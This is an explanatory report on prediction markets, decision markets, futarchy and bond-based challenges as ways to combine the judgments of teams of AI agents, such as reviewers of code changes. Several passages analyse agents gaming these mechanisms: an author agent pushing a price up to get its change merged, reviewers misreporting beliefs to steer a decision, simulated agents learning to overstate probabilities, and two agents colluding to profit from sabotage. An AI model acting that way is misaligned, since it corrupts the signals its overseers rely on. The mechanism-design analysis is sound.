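If B then moves the price from 70% to 40%, B pays A's score and receives its own. The sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices, no matter how many people trade in between. With N possible outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln N, which is $69.31 here. A sponsor that believes the change is 90% likely to be safe can start the price at 90%. This lowers its expected loss from $69.31 to about $32.51 if the traders eventually become certain of the right answer, but the loss could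 reach $230.26 if the change turns out to be unsafe.

Any choice of b is a compromise. With b at 10, the sponsor risks $6.93, but anyone with $5.11 can move the price from 50% to 70%. With b at 1,000, the same move costs $511, so careless trades distort the price little, but traders with small budgets can barely move it to reflect what they know. Other formulas don't remove the compromise, because Chen and Pennock prove that, for a given limit on the sponsor's loss, no market maker can be harder to move than another at every price. Hanson's rule is harder to move near 50% than one alternative they study, and easier to move near 0% and 100%.

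Hanson's logarithmic rule has another advantage when a market covers several related events. A trader can bet on rain on Tuesday, conditional on rain on Monday, without changing the market's probability of rain on Monday. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, only the logarithmic rule has this property.

For a small team, the main attraction is that the market works with any number of traders. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes market scoring rules as simple scoring rules when few people trade and automated market makers when many do. The drawback is that the price can reflect only the last trader's opinion instead of an average. After A and B have each traded once, it stands at 40%, which is B's opinion. A could push it back to 70%, and B could push it down again. They will stop when one learns something from the other's trades or decides that it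 can't afford to risk more. Experiments with markets made of language models, such as the one by Begin and colleagues, often use this rule, so each agent's budget and betting strategy matter a great deal.

### How wealth becomes a track record

The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, is one way to decide how much to risk on a bet. At even odds, a trader who expects to win with probability p should stake the fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth. Reviewer A, who expects to win with probability 70%, would stake 40%. If A wanted only to maximize its expected profit, it would stake everything each time, and would have less than a 3% chance of having any money left after ten such bets.

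The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. A's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when it wins and by 0.6 when it loses. These are the ratios of A's probabilities to the market's, 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, and their logarithms are 0.3365 and −0.5108, as in the market-maker trade. Each bet therefore changes the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth by the difference between its logarithmic score and the market's.

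A trader who believes "yes" has probability p buys it with the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth, where m is the market price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that when every trader bets this way in a market that matches buyers with sellers, the price becomes the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

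Suppose A and B start with $100 each. The price settles at 55 cents, halfway between 70 and 40. A stakes $33.33 on "safe" and B stakes $27.27 on "unsafe". If the change is safe, A ends with $127.27 and B with $72.73. If they then hold the same opinions about the next change, its price will be 59 cents. After 20 such changes, 14 of them safe, A would have about 97.5% of the money and the price would be about 69 cents, although neither reviewer had changed its mind.

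Money moves between the traders by Bayes' rule, as it did when Luo and colleagues' agents staked their whole balance, but these traders have less reason to exaggerate their beliefs. A Kelly bettor maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth by betting on its real belief, as long as its own trades don't move the price much.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses. The market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the share of the money that trader started with. With 100 equally rich traders, this limit is about 4.6 regardless of the number of questions, so the excess loss per question soon becomes negligible. In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 such traders fixed, random beliefs about a recurring event. The price closely followed the event's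 observed frequency, solely because money moved between traders.

The guarantee only compares the market with the best single trader, which may be mediocre. A weighted average also can't go beyond the most extreme belief in the group, even when the combined evidence justifies it. If agents A and B both start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that raises its estimate to 70%, the combined evidence supports about 84%. A market of Kelly bettors who stick to their own estimates would stay at 70%.

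Wealth also reflects old results. If a developer replaces the model behind reviewer A, the new model starts with the wealth the old one earned. Many human bettors stake only part of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their belief toward the market price before betting the full amount. In a simulation where all 100 traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, money stayed more evenly spread and recent outcomes had more influence on the price. This makes the price noisier when nothing is changing, but it may be useful when agents are being replaced or updated.

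### Does it have to be real money?

Economists have often assumed that markets forecast well because traders put their own money at risk. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. They compared prices on TradeSports, where each contract attracted an average of $7,530 in trades, with prices on NewsFutures, which used play money. NewsFutures gave its users free currency, topped them up if they ran low, and let the richest bid for a few prizes each month. (The lead author was its chief executive.)

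The two exchanges were almost equally accurate. On average, TradeSports gave the eventual loser a 43.9% chance of winning and NewsFutures gave it 43.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their prices for the same game differed by 3.4 points on average, so they weren't just copying the same odds. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th, while the simple average of the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th.

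The rankings make the markets' advantage look bigger than it was. The contestants' average gave the losing team a 44.3% chance, less than one percentage point more than either market did. *Prediction Without Markets* similarly criticizes the wider literature for concentrating on ranking forecasting methods and paying much less attention to the size of the differences between them.

Football is also an easy case for play money, because newspapers cover the teams closely and forecasters have little reason to lie. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge that the main remaining problem is how to weight opinions. Play money may even weight them better, because someone can bring inherited wealth to a real-money exchange, whereas people on NewsFutures mostly became rich by forecasting well. The most successful had up to 20,000 times their starting allowance.

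Results for other events are mixed. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) describes a comparison by Rosenbloom and Notz that again found no difference for team sports. But real money did significantly better at predicting whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall each day, and at predicting a small set of other events, including elections and tennis matches. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that well-informed traders go where they can profit from what they know. If so, real money improved the forecasts by attracting better forecasters, not by making the same people try harder or be more honest.

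Gruca and colleagues compared forecasts of box-office takings for 19 films. On an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets averaged 0.41 and the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange averaged 0.31. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = .067). However, in nine of the Iowa markets every trader was a business student who had been given $5 or $10 to trade with, so this is a weak test of people risking their own money.

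Their other result gives less support to the idea that wealth comes to reflect a trader's track record. If play money flows to good forecasters, the Hollywood exchange should have become more accurate over time, but its average error across 568 films was 0.37 in 1999, 0.30 in 2000, 0.33 in 2001 and 0.36 in 2002. Its membership grew from 350,000 to more than a million by 2003, and newcomers may have cancelled out the gains. If so, the weights improve reliably only when the group stays fairly stable.

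Hypermind (2026), a company that runs play-money markets, has published a more recent comparison. Its users all start with the same amount of play money and receive no more if they lose it, and the best traders share yearly cash prizes. Over 12 years and 1,141 markets, its average squared error was 0.119. Lower is better, here and in the rest of this section. After adjusting for the mix of topics, the company estimated 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi, the two largest real-money exchanges. But the comparison used only 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets, which covered different questions and periods from Hypermind's. Hypermind also scored its own prices over each market's whole life and the others only at the midpoint. The comparison supports Hypermind's cautious conclusion that the three are in the same range, but it doesn't show that play money is better.

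### Markets against polls that keep score

Comparing real-money markets with play-money markets can't show whether trading itself is useful, because people trade in both. To test that, researchers need to compare a market with asking people directly for probabilities.

The best experiment comparing prediction markets with polls is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, in which Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while poll members stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. Random assignment rules out the explanation that better forecasters chose the market.

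Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result to correct systematic errors, such as averages that stay too close to 50%. Markets already do something like this weighting, because prices reflect the latest trades and successful traders have more to bet, but a market price doesn't include the recalibration.

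The experiment therefore suggests that a good way of combining opinions matters more than having people trade on them. It doesn't isolate the effect of a stake, since both groups competed for rank and the poll members received scores as feedback. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the formula for combining opinions, because the winning polls had teams of up to 15 people who could share information, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*. The polls' win didn't depend on the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, because the comparison left them out, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

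The polls had their biggest advantage early in long-running questions, possibly because traders are reluctant to tie up their funds for months. In a real-money market, if money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 95 cents today. Page and Clemen (2013) found systematic bias in the prices of markets that lasted more than a month, and showed that the time value of money affects whether traders can profit by correcting it.

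Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, contrast psychologists, who usually ask people what they believe, with economists, who infer it from what people do. They argue that "just asking" is surprisingly informative, although markets had seemed to prove the economists right. Likewise, the accurate prices in the scientific replication markets described earlier are evidence for trading only to the extent that they beat a survey of the same researchers.

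The poll result is good news for a team of AI agents, because collecting probabilities and keeping score is simpler than running a market. Polling also lets the team choose which forecasters to use separately from which system should combine their forecasts, while a market bundles these choices together. Atanasov (2024) treats them as distinct questions for a manager. A team can drop or promote an agent based on its scores without giving it a balance.

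### Kalshi and Polymarket

Real-money markets became much larger in 2024. Traders exchanged roughly $3.6 billion on Polymarket's contract for the winner of the US presidential election, and more than $250 million on Kalshi's. Through that autumn, Donald Trump's chance of winning was 5 to 10 percentage points higher on prediction markets than in the leading poll-based models. Critics blamed the gap on the traders, who were mostly young men and didn't resemble the electorate.

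Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the criticism with records of individual trades from Kalshi. The critics were right about who was trading, as 86% of Kalshi's election traders were male and half were under 30. But the markets without tight betting limits forecast the national race more accurately than three poll-based models, with average daily squared errors of 0.166 to 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for the models.

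This difference is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Trump won, so a forecast of 50% every day would have scored 0.25, while a score of 0.17 corresponds to a forecast of about 59%. One election can't show which probability was better justified. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so Kalshi's better scores there are far from seven independent successes. The 19 Senate races are more informative. Kalshi again scored better than the models from *The Economist* and FiveThirtyEight, but someone who had bet on the models' forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have roughly broken even.

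In 24 House races, Kalshi's forecasts had an error of 0.241, against 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model. These markets had opened only six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total. A small group of agents would have a market more like these, with little money and little time, although an automated market maker would help with the shortage of trades.

The trading records are more useful as evidence of how prices form. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, which looks more like support for her than forecasting. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of where they lived. Prices apparently depended on a minority of active, profit-seeking traders, even though most participants may have been biased.

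PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, offers a partial check. Its error on the 2024 race was 0.219, between those of the other markets and the models. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the limit stops profit-seeking traders from betting enough to correct other traders' errors. This fits the evidence, but traders were not randomly assigned to the two exchanges, and the limit may also change who takes part. Money seems to matter here because it attracts skilled traders and gives them more influence on the price. The records can't show whether it makes any individual trader more honest.

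Even prices from very large markets need some correction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyzes 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and finds that political prices were persistently too close to 50%, so events priced at 70 cents happened more than 70% of the time. Prices in weather markets close to settlement were too far from 50%. A team that runs its own market would benefit from comparing past prices with outcomes and using the results to adjust new prices, as the researchers did with the polls.

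### Can a trader buy the forecast?

If people act on a price, someone may want to move it. Suppose a code change has a 70% chance of being safe and the market price matches, but the agent that wrote the change wants the price to be 90%. With b at 100, the agent must spend $109.86 to move it there. The agent will gain $25.13 if the change is safe and lose everything it spent if not, so its expected loss is $15.37.

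Anyone who knows that 70% is right can push the price back and expect to earn the $15.37 that the author loses on average. Begin and colleagues summarize Hanson's 2009 argument that manipulators can make a market more accurate in this way, because they give informed traders someone to profit from. The more often the author pushes the price, the more others can earn by studying the code.

This argument depends on how much traders earn by correcting the price. With b at 10, the same manipulation has an expected cost of only $1.54, and correcting it earns at most that much, which may not cover the cost of reviewing the change. The informed traders also need enough money, and enough time to correct the price before anyone acts on it. A limit on bets protects against a single rich manipulator, but evidence from PredictIt suggests that it also restricts the traders who would correct the price.

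The evidence from real markets is limited. Crane and Strumpf cite a finding by Rothschild and Sethi that prices on Intrade, a defunct exchange, leaned toward the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed. The same could happen in any system that weights opinions by money. In 2024, Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained Polymarket's high price for Trump, but he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the identity and motive of the trader behind the price had become known. The episode shows how hard it is to distinguish a manipulator from someone with strong convictions and a lot of money. It isn't evidence that markets resist manipulation, since there may have been none.

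*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* gives another reason not to assume that big traders make prices more accurate. On Kalshi, large political trades were associated with prices even more compressed toward 50%. The estimate for Polymarket was less precise.

A manipulator can also target the settlement instead of the price by influencing whoever decides whether the change was safe. Everything above assumes that the author gains little from a false price. If the team merges any change priced above 85%, and the author values a merge at more than $15.37, pushing the price up is worthwhile even at an expected loss.

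## Conditional markets that choose between actions

A team that merges every change priced above 85% is using its market to make decisions as well as forecasts. Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations do this deliberately, in what he called decision markets. For each option, traders bet on the outcome if the organization takes it. The organization compares the prices and takes the option with the best predicted outcome. Bets on that option settle as usual. Nobody can observe how the other options would have turned out, so the operator voids the bets on them and returns the money.

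Futarchy is Hanson's name for a government run this way. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), he proposes that voters elect representatives to oversee the measurement of national welfare, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he recommends using one standard measure for almost all big choices instead of picking a new one each time.

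A software team could do the same on a small scale. Suppose it can fix a bug with a quick patch or by rewriting the module. It opens a market on whether each fix would be safe and merges the one with the higher price.

### How a lie can pay

Say the patch trades at 60% and the rewrite at 80%. Reviewer A agrees with the rewrite's price but believes the patch is 70% likely to be safe. (The numbers come from Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), where a manager is choosing between two developers.)

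If A corrects the patch's price to 70%, the team still chooses the rewrite, so A gets its money back and earns nothing. But if A also sells the rewrite down to 69%, the team chooses the patch. A's trades on the patch then count, and the operator refunds its dishonest trades on the rewrite. With the automated market maker from the previous section and b at 100, A expects to earn $2.16. It would lose $3.07 on average on the rewrite trades if they counted, so A profits only because of the refund. The team ends up merging a change that is 70% likely to be safe instead of one that is 80% likely to be safe.

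Reviewer B can undo this if it also knows the rewrite's true chances, because it can buy at 69% and expect a profit once the team switches back. Overpricing is harder to undo. Suppose the rewrite is correctly priced at 72%, and A raises the patch's price from 60% to 73%. The team chooses the patch, and A expects to earn $1.94 despite overstating its belief. If B lowers the patch's price to 70%, the team switches to the rewrite and B gets a refund instead of a profit. B can expect to earn at most about 13 cents from correcting the patch's price, by lowering it to just above 72%, and the team would still choose the wrong option. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, traces this strategy to Othman and Sandholm, who first formalized the incentive problem.

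A better scoring rule can't solve the problem on its own. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be every trader's single best choice only if each option always has some chance of being taken. If the team is certain not to take the rewrite, no payment can depend on how the rewrite would have turned out. Two traders who disagree only about the rewrite then expect the same payment from any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

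### Leaving some of the choice to chance

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose is to choose at random, with every option possible, and to divide each trader's score by the probability of the option taken. For example, the team might take the higher-priced option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If it takes the option that had a probability of 0.1, it multiplies the payouts by 10. If it takes the favorite, it multiplies them by about 1.11. A 10% chance of a tenfold payment is worth the same on average as a certain payment of the normal size, so A no longer gains by steering the choice:

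| What A does | Expected profit if the team always takes the higher price | Expected profit with the 90/10 draw and scaled payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly (70% and 80%) | $0 | $2.16 |
| Sells the rewrite down to 69% | $2.16 | −$0.91 |

The harm from bad choices depends on the alternatives. Here the patch is nearly as good as the rewrite, so the average chance of a safe change falls only from 80% to 79%. If the patch were only 20% likely to be safe, the average would fall to 74%.

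Payments also become volatile. The team takes the rewrite 90% of the time, and an honest A then earns nothing. The other 10% of the time, A either wins $154 or loses $288. The team could make bad choices rarer by giving the patch only a 1% chance, but A would then win $1,542 or lose $2,877 whenever the patch was chosen. The sponsor's largest possible loss grows in the same way, and has no limit as the patch's probability approaches zero.

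Chen and colleagues show how to use the sponsor's budget to calculate each option's minimum chance of being chosen. If the patch's price has risen from 50% to 70%, the sponsor might owe traders $33.65 before that amount is divided by the patch's chance of being chosen. With $1,000 to spend, the sponsor must give the patch at least a 3.4% chance. Once every option has its minimum, the remaining probability can go to the favorite.

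Wang offers a version in which traders can't lose more than they pay for their contracts. They pay up front and get no refund if the team chooses another option. Each "patch is safe" contract pays $10 if the team chooses the patch and it proves safe. If the team has a 10% chance of choosing the patch, a trader who believes the patch is 70% likely to be safe should value the contract at 70 cents (0.1 × 0.7 × $10).

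The harder problem may be getting traders to believe that the team will go through with the draw. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible. Wang gives the example of a doctor, for whom choosing the treatment with worse predicted results looks unethical. A team of AI agents could put the draw in code that the agents can inspect, but people would still have to accept merging a change that traders had rated worse.

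The guarantee also assumes that traders don't mind risk, don't plan to trade again, and don't care which option wins, but the agent that wrote the patch probably does care. In a later journal article, Chen and colleagues study an alternative in which the decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an action. This avoids the lottery if the expert's incentives match the decision maker's, but it doesn't use what everyone else knows.

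### What a decision reveals

Prices can mislead even when traders bet honestly. Suppose traders think the patch is 70% likely to be safe, but they know that the team leader will test it privately and merge it only if it passes. They should pay more than 70 cents for a contract that counts only if the team merges the patch, because a merged patch will have passed the test. Their price is a good forecast of how safe the patch will be if the leader merges it, but it overstates how safe it would be to merge it untested.

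The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this objection to futarchy in general in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In the example, the chair of Tesla's board is considering firing Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have also heard that the chair may secretly want to ruin Musk. If she fired him, the rumor would seem more likely to be true, and she might go on to damage the company. Traders would therefore expect a lower share price if she fires him, even though firing him would itself raise the price.

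Dynomight argues that letting prices make the decision doesn't help. Suppose an organizer will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. If traders expect someone to find out which kind B is before the market closes, they should pay close to $1 for a contract on it. If B always lands heads, its price stays high and the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, so the organizer doesn't flip it and traders get a refund. B therefore has the higher price even though it is less likely than A to land heads.

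Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, and revealed which kind of coin B was a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders had priced B well above A, as Dynomight predicted. By the close, the prices were right.

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepts that the early prices were badly biased. But he says the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then makes the decision. He recommends avoiding that order. If it isn't clear when the decision will come, the organizer can open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

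In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also advises letting prices make the decision directly, or letting the people who decide trade too, so that prices reflect what they know. He suggests that the organization announce when it will decide and measure prices over a short period just before then. He also suggests rejecting 5% of accepted proposals at random, which he considers much less harmful than sometimes adopting rejected ones. This would do little unless some contracts settled only on the random rejections. If half of all proposals passed, only about one rejection in 20 would be random, so the price conditional on rejection would still mostly reflect ordinary rejections.

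A stronger version of the objection needs no outside information. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would make the country slightly worse off. But if traders believe that markets approve such a project only when the economy is strong, they will expect higher welfare if the market approves it. The "approve" price then exceeds the "reject" price, so the statue is built. A useful bailout could fail for the opposite reason, because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would barely weaken the link between approval and a strong economy. If good times led to approval 90% of the time, the coin flips would lower that rate only to 88%.

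This argument seems most convincing while traders are still learning from one another. If prices already reflect what everyone knows just before the market closes, traders learn nothing new from approval. Anyone who thinks the bull is a waste can then sell the overpriced "approve" contracts and expect to profit if it goes ahead. This holds only if no new information arrives before the decision. Hanson writes that theory can only partly settle the question, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

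The field evidence is ambiguous. Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like car features if the company tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that low and intermediate prices were far too high. The bronze-bull article suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have unwound those markets, which could also explain the prices.

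A team of AI agents should give traders every test result that its leader has, then freeze the evidence and have the leader decide at once. If the leader will see more evidence before deciding, the prices reflect what each choice would reveal about that evidence, and they shouldn't be read as the effects of the choices.

### MetaDAO

The longest-running documented use of futarchy is in cryptocurrency. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that manages shared funds through programs on a blockchain, usually by letting members vote with tokens. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, replaces the vote with a pair of markets. Hanson advises MetaDAO, according to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*.

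Each proposal opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the organization's own token. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, traders consider only whether the decision would raise or lower the token's price. If the token trades at $1.05 in the pass market and $1.00 in the fail market, traders expect it to be worth 5% more if the proposal passes than if it fails. Alea Research explains that each organization can set how long trading lasts, how much money the markets must hold, and how far the pass price must exceed the fail price for the proposal to pass.

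MetaDAO ran 62 of these decisions for nine organizations, including itself, between its launch in November 2023 and early 2025, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025). After a new version launched in May 2024, traders exchanged $2.26 million in 10,318 trades, or about $219 per trade and $54,000 per decision. These markets were closer in size to Kalshi's markets on small House races than to its presidential market. One organization, Sanctum, had 1,648 participants over four decisions, though Galaxy warns that some may have been hoping for free tokens.

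These figures measure participation and can't show whether the decisions were good. If a proposal passes, observers can compare the token's later price with the pass price, but they can't see what the price would have been after a rejection. MetaDAO could find out by deciding some close cases at random, which would also help with the incentive problem.

A token's price may be a better target for futarchy than national welfare. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* concedes that where confidence itself drives a token's value, a proposal that signals confidence may actually raise that value. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to lift the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value for token holders. Its remedies need human reviewers, so the process can't be both fully automatic and open to everyone. *Delegation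 and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may end up designing the markets that replace a broad vote.

Many organizations have been cautious about futarchy. Jito and Drift used MetaDAO for some decisions but kept ordinary token voting, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*. MetaDAO's co-founder told the outlet that people found futarchy harder to learn than expected. The platform has since grown by launching new organizations that use futarchy from the start. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six token launches in the last quarter of 2025, compared with one in each earlier quarter. MetaDAO also began setting aside part of the money in each new token's trading pool for its decision markets, which should make those markets more liquid.

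### Agents that learn inside a decision market

Wang's thesis at Massey University studies learning agents that face the same kind of choice thousands of times in a decision market. The agents are simple programs with 12 adjustable weights each, not language models.

In each round, a decision maker chooses between two urns and wants one of the "red" type. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Each agent secretly draws one ball from one of the urns. The agents then take turns adjusting the probability that each urn is red. The decision maker takes the urn with the higher final probability 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It pays each agent for the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous report, divided by the probability of choosing the urn it took. The agents start with random weights and learn from these payments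 what a red or blue ball implies.

Wang compared groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with a central learner that saw all the balls. Both learned to give probabilities very close to the correct ones and chose red urns about equally often. They did worse than an ideal chooser with the same information, which Wang attributes to the 10% of choices that were deliberately bad. The central learner needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the groups did not, probably because each agent only had to learn to use one ball and the previous report.

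Here the payouts taught the agents both to interpret their evidence and to report it accurately. Luo and colleagues' experiments couldn't test whether payouts could do this, since their payouts never changed a forecast. The agents also kept their draws private, which could matter for companies that want to cooperate without sharing customer data.

Wang then had the decision maker always take the urn with the higher probability and paid the agents without scaling. A single agent sometimes learned the lie from the patch example, reporting too low a probability for one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. But in most runs it learned to report accurately, even though lying would have paid more. After drawing a blue ball, it never learned to lie. A small understatement would have lost money without changing the choice, and only a large one would have paid, so an agent that learns by small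 adjustments was unlikely to discover the profitable lie.

With three agents, the first learned to overstate the probabilities for both urns, and the other two corrected them. The final reports were about as accurate as with the random draw, so a team that looked only at the quality of its decisions would not have noticed that the first agent took far more than its share of the rewards.

The random draw may still be necessary. These agents mostly failed to find the profitable lies, but a language model that can work through the payout rule might find them before its first trade. Wang's agents also had no outside interest in which urn won.

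The thesis ends with a way to avoid the random draw. The decision maker keeps some evidence of its own and rewards agents for predicting that evidence instead of the final outcome. For example, a team could run hidden tests on both the patch and the rewrite, and have agents forecast the results. The team can score every forecast whichever version it merges, so it can merge the better one. In Wang's simulation, where the decision maker drew a ball of its own, three agents trained this way performed about as well as a calculation that used all the information. The method depends on the hidden tests being a good guide to safety, because agents rewarded for predicting test results have no reason to mention a flaw that the tests would miss.

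## Bonds on proposals and objections

A decision market needs traders to price every option, even when everyone agrees. With bonds, the group only has to act when somebody disagrees. For a code change, the usual sequence looks like this:

1. The agent that wrote the change proposes to merge it and posts a $100 bond.
2. A waiting period opens, perhaps 24 hours, in which anyone may inspect the change.
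3. Anyone who thinks the change is unsafe can object by posting a matching $100.
4. If nobody objects, the team merges the change and returns the bond.
5. If somebody objects, a judge, a jury or a vote decides who is right. The loser forfeits its bond, and part of it goes to the winner.

*Token-Curated Registries 1.0* describes an early version of this for lists, such as a list of top colleges. An applicant deposits tokens to add an entry, a challenger matches the deposit, and token holders vote. The loser forfeits their deposit, and the registry's rules set the winner's share of it. If that share is half in the code review, a successful objector gains $50 and the other $50 pays for the judging.

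### When an objection is worth filing

Take a reviewer who has a chance q of winning the dispute. Winning brings a reward R, losing costs the bond B, and checking the change costs c. The reviewer should object if

qR − (1 − q)B > c, which means q > (B + c) / (B + R).

With a bond of $100, a reward of $50 and a checking cost of $5, the threshold is 105/150, or 70%. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) derives the same condition for watchers who dispute claims about damage done by AI agents. If the winner took the loser's whole bond, the threshold would fall to 52.5%, and it would approach 50% as the checking cost approached zero.

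This works well against careless objections. A reviewer with a 40% chance of winning expects to lose $45, so it keeps quiet. But the formula doesn't account for how bad the flaw would be. Suppose the reviewer sees a 20% chance that the change will delete customer data, at a cost of $10,000. The expected damage is $2,000, and the team would gladly wait a day to investigate. But the reviewer expects to lose $75 by objecting, so it doesn't report the possible data loss, even though it would report a probable spelling mistake on a button.

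It can be worse than that, because q is the chance of winning the dispute, not the chance of harm. If the judge asks whether the change is probably unsafe, an objector who honestly estimates a 20% chance of harm will lose almost every time. If the judge asks whether the risk is above 5%, the same objection could be very likely to win. Rewording the question is easy, though a judge may find it hard to tell whether a risk is 2% or 20%.

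Other remedies change the money. The table shows how far each would lower the threshold in this example.

| Rule | Lowest chance of winning at which an objection pays |
|---|---|
| Original rules | 70% |
| Team pays the cost of checking | 66.7% |
| Opening bond of $5 for the objector | 18.2% |
| Reward of $500 for severe flaws | 17.5% |
| Full refund for reasonable objections that lose | 10% |

Paying reviewers to check barely helps here, because most of the reviewer's expected loss comes from the bond. Such payment helps when the problem is getting anyone to check at all.

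A small opening bond makes the 20% warning worth filing if the first ruling is final. If the loser can keep appealing by posting ever larger bonds, a rich proposer can outlast a poor objector. But the objection is public by then, and another reviewer who finds it convincing can take over the dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that lowering the objector's bond relative to the proposer's also makes it cheaper to obstruct good claims.

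Scaling the reward to the harm avoided gives agents more reason to object to more harmful proposals, but the proposer posted only $100, so the team must pay most of the $500 reward itself. A developer who controls two agents could also profit from sabotage by having one submit a broken change and the other object to it, losing $100 and collecting $500. A reward larger than the proposer's forfeited bond is therefore risky unless the team knows who controls each agent.

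Refunds avoid that, and they lower the threshold most. But someone then has to judge whether an objection was right and, if it wasn't, whether it was reasonable.

### When nobody checks

Optimistic rollups are the largest family of systems built around a challenge period. A rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain, then posts the results to it. Validators can dispute a result during the challenge period, and users cannot withdraw deposits until it ends. According to *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023), a validator must stake currency to make a challenge and loses the stake if the challenge is wrong.

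The high threshold causes few problems in this setting, because a validator can rerun the transactions and be nearly certain whether the result is correct. The difficulty is getting validators to rerun them. Landis describes the "verifier's dilemma": if there are never any errors, there are never any rewards, so validators have no reason to check.

In the code-review example, suppose checking costs $5 and always finds any flaw. If a fraction f of changes are flawed, a lone checker earns 50f − 5 dollars per change on average, so checking pays only if more than 10% of changes are flawed. Below that, a checker who cares only about money stops looking. Authors can then be careless without being caught until flaws become common enough for checking to pay again. These rewards alone therefore can't keep the flaw rate near zero. Similarly, in Landis's model of rollups, the incentives don't match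 the behavior the designers expect.

Bigger bonds help to some extent. If both sides posted $1,000 and the winner gained $500, checking would pay once 1% of changes were flawed. But an uncertain reviewer would still need a 67% chance of winning, and a mistaken ruling would cost an honest author ten times as much. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) shows this trade-off in simulations of operators who run AI models for others. Confiscating the whole stake left strategic cheats with net losses of 84% to 87%, but one false alarm also wiped out an honest operator's stake.

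AI could help by making checks cheaper. At 5 cents per check and the original $50 reward, checking breaks even when one change in a thousand is flawed. If the check misses half the flaws, those flaws remain and the break-even rate doubles to two in a thousand. This is a promising use for AI agents, but *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agents in blockchain systems, found no project that reported using them in production to monitor whether organizations carried out the proposals they had passed.

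The other approach is to reward checking even when there is nothing to find. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes two versions:

- Truebit, a system for verifying computations, has participants occasionally post wrong results on purpose, so that checkers always have something to catch.
- The designers of Arbitrum, a rollup, introduced "attention challenges", which threaten validators with a penalty to make them verify results.

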